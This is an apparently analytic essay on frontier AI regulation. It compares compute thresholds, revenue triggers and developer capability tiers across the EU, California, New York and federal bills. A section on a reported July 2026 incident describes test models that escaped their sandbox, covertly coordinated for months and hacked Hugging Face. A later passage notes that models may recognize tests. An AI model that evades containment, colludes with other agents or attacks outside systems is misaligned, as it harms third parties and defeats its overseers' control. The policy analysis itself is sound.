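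As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision would make federal law a floor for AI legislation and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act.

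An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to go through a federal testing program at the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system. It also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold would therefore be nearly as hard to change as an ordinary statute. A lower threshold may also be under discussion. In an October 2026 post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He said the bill's threshold starts at 10^25.

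### Graduated duties and single lines

Only the EU makes duties heavier as compute rises, and its highest threshold is 10^25 operations. The American laws and bills that have further steps base those steps on money. Under SB 53, two companies with the same revenue have the same duties even if one has trained a model with just over 10^26 operations and the other has trained one with a hundred times as much compute. Tiers based on money resemble the extra capital that Basel rules require of the largest and most interconnected banks, in addition to the capital set by risk weights.

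| Regime | Compute line | Second condition | Legal effect | Who can change the line | Do duties rise in steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Reports to the government | Secretary of Commerce | No: two lines, same duties |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, with an indicative 10^23 for general-purpose models | None; the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; testing, mitigation, incident reports, security | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yes, by compute |
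| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Model and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | Legislature, after yearly advice | Yes, by revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Legislature | Heavier duties depend on revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Follows the California model | Large frontier developers | As in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Legislature | Heavier duties depend on developer size |
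| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, at two levels | Reports, then framework and audit, then continuous verification | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only | Yes, three tiers by money |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | None | Federal testing before deployment | Congress, by joint resolution | No: single line |

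## Training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capability

The compute thresholds in these laws all depend on a figure that the developer calculates, either from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it.

### Counting the operations

The design method applies to transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them with its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

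$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and 38% of California's. EU law would presume that such a model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

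The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Real totals are lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sixteen thousand newer chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 70 days at 40% utilization, roughly the Llama total. At 30% utilization, the same chips would need 93 days.

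The design method can badly overestimate training compute for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP if all parameters are counted and 3.3 × 10^24 if only the active ones are. The lower figure is right because idle parameters add no operations. It puts the model at a third of the EU threshold instead of six times the threshold.

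Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines are meant to count the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, including pre-training (the first long run on general data), later fine-tuning on narrower data, and the generation of artificial training data. California's rule, as reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts), and other material modifications. It does not mention artificial data.

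Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Yet they also reported that improvements made after pre-training, which this count would leave out, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties once the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1, that means about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. In California, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on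 the model, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model does not qualify. The vetoed bill SB 1047, in the version that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces, counted a fine-tuned model separately only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and also cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

### The dispute of 2024

Heim and Koessler's 2024 case for compute rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to come with more capabilities. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people are likely to rely on it. Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

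Heim and Koessler accepted that test results follow risk more closely than compute does, but thought those results come too late to decide which models need attention in the first place. They preferred compute for practical reasons. It is available before training begins, and outsiders can check it, at least in principle, because a cloud company knows how much computing a customer has used and can confirm the amount without revealing anything about the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies.

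Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in an essay the same year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned the essay into a primer for policymakers. It contrasts compute with the birth-weight thresholds doctors use for newborns, where good evidence connects the measure directly to the harm. The connection is weaker for AI because capability also depends on data quality, architecture and work done after pre-training. Risk, in turn, depends on more than capability, including what the training data contain, who uses the model and for what, and how much effort went into making it safe.

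To show that small models can beat large ones, the primer cites the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters. The smaller model has 4% of the parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the design method, the totals are about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute. The example still supports Hooker, but much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. The primer also says that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds then in force, so regulators might overlook present risks, but Llama 3.1 passed the EU's threshold in the same month.

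Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. If a threshold only selects models for closer examination, it can include some harmless ones, since the examination will clear them. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, but a poor one to the complaint that they catch too few, because nobody examines a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Both sides thought that better algorithms would gradually weaken the link between compute and capability, and they disagreed mainly about how soon that would matter.

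A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Governor Newsom's expert group, concluded that compute should not be used alone. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, explains why the group found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad. A small model that helps design malware would deserve scrutiny, while a large one that only does business analytics might not. The factors it lists include a model's emerging capabilities, who has access to it, and how it behaves in adversarial testing. These all indicate danger more directly than compute does, but most are unknown until the model exists. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, used none of these factors and added only the revenue test.

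### The evidence since then

Algorithms have improved quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, 38 months before December 2026. If the trend continued, a developer could now match what 10^26 operations bought then with

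$$10^{26} \times 2^{-38/8} \approx 4 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is less than half of the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough. Halving times from 5 to 14 months were compatible with the data, which puts the answer anywhere between 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25. It also measures how well models predict text, which is some distance from how well they can attack a computer network.

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on most benchmarks. It came out five months later and used less than a tenth of the training compute. This comparison is unusually easy to check because anyone can download both models, and DeepSeek and Meta both published the numbers needed to estimate training compute.

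Reinforcement learning now takes up a larger share of training compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing that reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended, would have missed about half the total. The EU and California chose the better rule by counting both, although it is harder to apply. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts before updating its parameters, using about two operations per parameter per token. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the final training data would omit this compute. Even a correct total is harder to interpret than it was in 2024, because an operation used to practise mathematics or programming may add more to a dangerous skill than one used to process web pages.

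Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is hard for any compute-counting rule to handle. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After long reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model, it solved 72.6%. The EU rule would count the compute that R1 used to write the examples. But if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, writing them took only about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the EU threshold. Training R1 took far more compute, but that counts toward R1's total. A rule could also add it to the smaller model's total, but a developer that trains on another company's outputs often has no way to know the figure.

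A model's abilities also depend on how much computing it gets while in use. OpenAI showed this in September 2024 with its o1 model's results on the same competition. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The parameters and training compute were the same each time. Someone who wants a very good answer to one harmful question can buy those extra attempts. A regulator that relies on training compute therefore has to assume how much computing users will use, and that assumption will become outdated as computing gets cheaper.

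These findings show that training compute can be a poor guide to dangerous capability, but they don't establish whether this is true of the models that matter most. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, California's definition of a frontier model excludes most of that year's models from a company that is plainly at the frontier.

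SB 53 still covers Anthropic itself as a large frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But the safety framework and release reports that the law requires have to cover only frontier models. Anthropic may well apply its own safety policy to its other models, but California does not require it. The EU's rules could still cover many of those models, since a model can be far below California's threshold of 10^26 and well above the EU's 10^25.

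Leading developers rarely publish parameter counts, training tokens or chip hours for their best models, which weakens the argument that outsiders can check compute. Cloud companies could supply some of the missing information, but only if they are required to. Until then, regulators depend on what developers choose to disclose.

A thousandfold difference in training compute still indicates a difference in capability. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to rival the best ones, and a developer that trains two models by the same method will usually get the better one from the longer run. Compute therefore remains a reasonable way to rule out the great majority of models. It is much less reliable for deciding which of the best few hundred are dangerous, yet American laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for that purpose. Heim and Koessler expected deliberate avoidance of thresholds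 to be largely self-defeating because less compute usually produces a weaker model, while Cohere's primer warned that thresholds would encourage gaming.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Further details came out in August. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents had secretly communicated and cooperated before the attack, and Constantin reports that the breakout had lasted for months.

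SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, although a frontier AI law might be expected to bring such an event to light. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Accounts differ on why the law did not require a report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which is easy to confuse with the compute threshold. OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the problem was the models' stage of development. McCandlish's disclosure raises a third possibility, that the models were too small for the law to cover.

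The statute's definition of a critical safety incident largely settles the question. It has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

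PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, shortens the list to "certain deadly harms, loss of control, and deceptive techniques outside testing", but the full text covers loss of control only if somebody is hurt. OpenAI had obviously lost control of its models in the Hugging Face hack, but nobody has reported any injuries. The hack also fell far short of a catastrophe in the law's sense, so only the deception category could plausibly have applied. Agents that cooperate covertly for months may well be deceiving their developer, but OpenAI could argue that stealing data from one company does not show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The state evidently did not think the category applied.

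So the definition alone excluded the incident, regardless of how much compute had gone into the models. SB 1047 supports this reading because it had the same threshold of 10^26 operations but a broader definition. Its reportable incidents included a model autonomously doing something no user had asked for and a critical failure of the developer's controls, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but the two bills' definitions support him on this incident.

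California's response also focuses on the definition. In his September order, Newsom asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" that would cover the recent ones. None of the order's four requests concerns the compute threshold. The November report that followed recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California. OpenAI proposed narrower wording that covers conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This wording would closely fit the Hugging Face hack, but it could miss an escaped model that copied itself to a rented server and stole nothing.

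The compute threshold could still undermine the reform. Every category of critical safety incident depends on the term "frontier model", which excludes models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the legislature broadens the list of incidents without changing that term, a developer could lose control of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and not have to report it. The same could happen if a model escapes partway through training, because it may not have passed the threshold yet. Both cases are plausible after McCandlish's disclosure. The simplest remedy would be to require covered developers to report serious incidents involving any of their models.

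### Other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 to regulate companies, rather than individual models, based on their annual AI spending. Such a rule would apply whether a capability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation, and whether or not the company had released the model. Their proposal looks better now than when they made it, because the developments that made training compute a less reliable measure all took place inside companies that spend enormous sums.

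Annual spending is also a better measure than the cost of a single training run. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run for DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, but this excluded the research and experiments that made such a cheap run possible. A test based on total spending would include them. But accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, which is hard for a company that also runs a search engine. And a small company that distilled a dangerous model on a modest budget would have no obligations under this test.

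The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures of company size: valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in annual AI research spending or AI revenue, training compute above 10^26 FLOP, and more than 500 AI employees. To be covered, a company would also need to develop or control AI systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). This added requirement makes sense if the aim is to leave large but harmless companies alone. However, the commission would have to measure capability before any duties began, which removes the main advantage of a trigger based on simple facts.

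Another option is to define the frontier by performance and cover any model whose benchmark scores come within some distance of the best. Such a rule would keep up with technical progress without anyone revising a number, which is roughly what the title of the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls for. It would have covered a capable Claude model regardless of its compute. But a developer can't know its distance from the best model until it has trained its own and its rivals have published theirs. And like the standard for California's yearly review, a relative test would stop covering older models that had become no safer, at about the time more people could afford to run them.

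A regulator could also look at how much computing a developer has available to run its models, which is its inference capacity. President Biden's order contained something similar, a duty to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. With 100 billion active parameters and 10% utilization, a cluster of that size could produce

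$$\frac{0.1 \times 10^{20}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 5 \times 10^{7} \text{ tokens per second},$$

or enough for a million agents that each write 50 tokens per second. This is a useful measure of some dangers, such as a large group of agents that conducts cyberattacks or speeds up AI research inside a company. Outsiders can also estimate it from chip purchases and electricity use. It is nearly useless for others, because a single user needs very little computing to get instructions for making a pathogen. It would also sweep in cloud companies that mostly run other people's harmless models.

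| Trigger | When the figure is available | Can outsiders check it? | Typical dangerous case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate, before training | With records from the developer or a cloud company | A capable model trained efficiently or by distillation |
| Annual AI spending | After the accounts close, or from a budget | Yes, through an audit | A dangerous model from a small company |
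| Distance from the best models | After training and testing | Yes, with access to the model | An older model that remains dangerous |
| Inference capacity | When the chips are installed | Largely, from chip purchases and power use | A harmful answer that takes little computing |

When lawmakers add a second trigger to compute, they must choose between "and" and "or". SB 53 joins compute and revenue with "and" for its heavier duties. This means fewer companies are covered unnecessarily, but it cannot add any model that falls below the compute threshold. With "or", a developer would be covered if it passed 10^26 operations or spent $1 billion a year, so a model that a large laboratory trained with less compute would also be covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is right that compute should not be the only trigger, but a second trigger would add models like most of the Claude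 models of 2026 only if it were joined by "or".

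## Capability tiers and how a model is assigned to one

Developers define the tiers in their own safety policies by what a model can do, because training compute is a poor guide to which of the largest models are dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic adopted the first such policy in 2023, that eleven other companies have adopted similar ones, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them.

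A complete tier describes an ability, a test for it, and the safeguards that apply if a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four thresholds. The first is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For models past this threshold, Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) with exemptions only for trusted users, and guards the model weights against theft. The policy does not include a test, because Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

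A model reaches the second threshold when it can replace the rare specialists who could design new weapons capable of as much damage as COVID-19. The other two thresholds depend partly on how people use the model. One covers AI systems with enough access and responsibility that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The other covers AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up.

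OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it deploys such a model. A model at the Critical level could open entirely new pathways to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It adds early-warning tests with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the critical level.

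The EU's Code of Practice, one of the ways to comply with the AI Act, requires developers to define their own measurable, capability-based tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Every developer must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework. The Code has therefore partly standardized the list of risks, but each developer still sets its own tier boundaries.

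| Framework | Who defines the tiers | Who places a model in one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Its leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's rules | The developer, which reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office |

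In all four cases the developer answers both questions, but a different party could answer each. In credit regulation, for example, a rating agency grades a borrower and regulators set the risk weight for each grade. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three arrangements for AI. Developers can assign their own models to tiers quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Statutory thresholds have authority, but they are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would publish the criteria and certify assignments.

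### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional commitment to the second. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's analysis concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep.

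The rewrite also dropped the lists of controls attached to future capability levels, because Anthropic had found the lists too rigid. A developer should now make a "strong argument" that, for example, small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with its models. Four smaller revisions followed. Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research in April and July, and the threshold for new weapons in May. The late April revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

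OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new Preparedness Framework was coming. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

These changes make the tiers less like standard risk weights. A standard risk weight is the same for every bank, but two developers could make very different arguments for the same model and each consider its own strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

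### Three ways to assign a model

Suppose a developer tests a model and thinks there is a 30% chance that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The assignment rule determines whether the model belongs in the higher tier.

If a developer must find the capability present before its model moves to the higher tier, a 30% chance that the model has it is too low, and the model stays in the lower tier. Careless testing also keeps it there, since a developer that doesn't look hard will find nothing. If the developer must rule the capability out, 30% is far too high and the model moves up. Careless testing then works against the developer, because it can't rule the capability out. Under a presumption, the developer doesn't need an estimate, because the model's compute or another observable fact puts it in the higher tier until evidence moves it.

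Anthropic used the ruling-out rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In one trial, people with access to Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans from people with only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence.

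The ruling-out rule puts the burden of proof on the developer but lets the developer judge whether it has met that burden. Early in 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. If a regulator had been the judge and had agreed with METR, Anthropic would have had to accept the stricter tier or produce better evidence.

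Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much exact wording matters. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Twice the pace means two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more chips normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, at the doubled pace they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

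In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version of the same document added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 6 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

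Anthropic announced four days later that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's investor filing, which bases the decision on expectations about future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before the announcement and stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's research as a whole.

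The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the acceleration was certain. But if a strict rule had required it to act unless it could rule out the acceleration, it would probably have acted in August, when it wrote in a private report that a doubling was plausible. The practical effect of the November decision is also unclear. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. That requirement may not apply when Anthropic has met the threshold only by expecting the acceleration.

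OpenAI also acted on incomplete evidence with its Astra model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for its research. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI has since rated the model Critical.

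No developer's framework assigns tiers by presumption, and the EU's presumption does not specify safeguards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards that could lead to a system closer to one that does both. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold. Downes (2026) thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. According to Downes, it suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely next tokens, and a lower figure is better. Perplexity has an advantage as a trigger because it measures the finished model rather than the inputs used to train it, but it could miss skills that a model acquires through reinforcement learning.

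### An illustrative presumptive scheme

The scheme below is an illustration that nobody has proposed. Its compute figures come from existing laws and the 2023 executive order, and may not be the right ones.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed ability | No significant help with severe harm | Significant help to people with basic training | Work that otherwise needs rare experts, or long autonomous projects |
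| Trigger (any one is enough) | A general-purpose model above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP mainly on biological sequence data | Above 10^26 FLOP, or use in large-scale, fully autonomous research |
| Default safeguards | Documentation and incident reports | Tier 1 safeguards, restricted staff access, filters and monitoring for outside users, no publication of weights | Tier 2 safeguards, an isolated network, monitoring of all internal use, a tested way to halt the model |
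| Evidence that moves a model down | None (lowest tier) | Trials in which people with basic training do no better with the model than without it | Failure at expert tasks, even with many attempts and generous computing; an end to the autonomous research |
| Evidence that moves a model up | A test or incident that shows Tier 2 ability | A test or incident that shows Tier 3 ability | None (highest tier) |

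A model starts in the highest tier that any trigger indicates. Toh and Jain use the same rule in their three-tier scheme, which governs who may use a model. In their scheme, compute can raise a model's tier but never lower it, and a model may go provisionally into the next tier up if its developer has not yet shown that it is safe.

The starting tier here applies separately to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action, and the model's tier in each field then changes with the evidence for that field. Only the regulator can move a model to a lower tier. The highest remaining tier determines the security required for the model's weights, because anyone who steals them gets all of the model's abilities.

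Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters, all active, and 30 trillion tokens of training data. Pre-training will take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer budgets another 2.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 6 × 10^25 puts the model in Tier 2 in all three fields before training starts, so the developer has to restrict access to the weights from the first day.

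After training, the developer fine-tunes the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then runs a trial with biology graduates. Graduates who use the model write no better plans than those who use only the internet. The regulator accepts the result and moves the model to Tier 1 for weapons, so the developer can switch off the biology filters, which had also been blocking students' harmless questions. The model also scores low on the developer's cyber tests when it gets one attempt per task, but with fifty attempts it breaks into several of the test systems. It therefore stays in Tier 2 for cyberattacks, and the developer still may not publish the weights.

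Six months later the company sets thousands of copies to work on unattended AI research. This moves the model to Tier 3 for autonomous action, although its training compute has not changed, and the weights have to go onto an isolated network. If the rule had assigned tiers by finding, the same model would have started in Tier 1 in every field, and the developer could have published the weights before anyone made fifty attempts.

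### Two difficult cases

The scheme's compute triggers can miss capable biological models. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. That works out to roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the general trigger for Tier 2 but above the biological one. Its predecessor, Evo, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every trigger in the table. Yet in 2025 researchers used fine-tuned versions of both models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

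Those viruses do not infect people, but the result shows that a model trained with little compute can still be capable in a narrow field. A trigger based on training data would work better. It could cover, for example, any model trained on the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect animals and plants, so they could have shown that such a trigger did not apply. But once the model's weights were public, someone else could add the missing genomes through fine-tuning, so evidence about the original model would not be enough. Toh and Jain cite a similar problem with chatbots, in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

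The default safeguards also suit Evo 2 badly. A filter for dangerous questions doesn't work on a model whose inputs and outputs are DNA sequences, and a ban on publishing weights would hinder the scientists who download the model. Biological models need their own list of safeguards as well as their own trigger.

The largest Llama 3.1 model is an example of a large but weak model by the standards of December 2026. Its training compute would put it in Tier 2, while DeepSeek-V3, which is about as capable, would start in Tier 1. This difference is an error, and Meta could correct it fairly easily for weapons. Before releasing Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta had volunteers plan fictional chemical and biological attacks, and found that the model gave them no significant advantage over the internet alone. A regulator might well accept that evidence. It should not count the existence of better models in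 Llama's favor, because Llama's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on how it compares with them.

DeepSeek-V3's developer has no reason to ask for a higher tier, so nothing would correct the error automatically. The regulator has to run its own tests on the model or use tests by outsiders.

### Uneven abilities, late tests and early mistakes

Some critics would object that a single tier cannot describe a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at biology. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2024, when it stopped using its safety levels as labels for whole models so that it could match safeguards to specific capabilities. It ran into it again in 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Separate tiers for each field deal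 with most of the objection, but they do not help with the security of the weights, where the most dangerous capability has to determine the protection for the whole model.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, so models score too high for the tests to separate them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, the company also told investors in November that it had once noticed an acceleration in its research only after it had happened.

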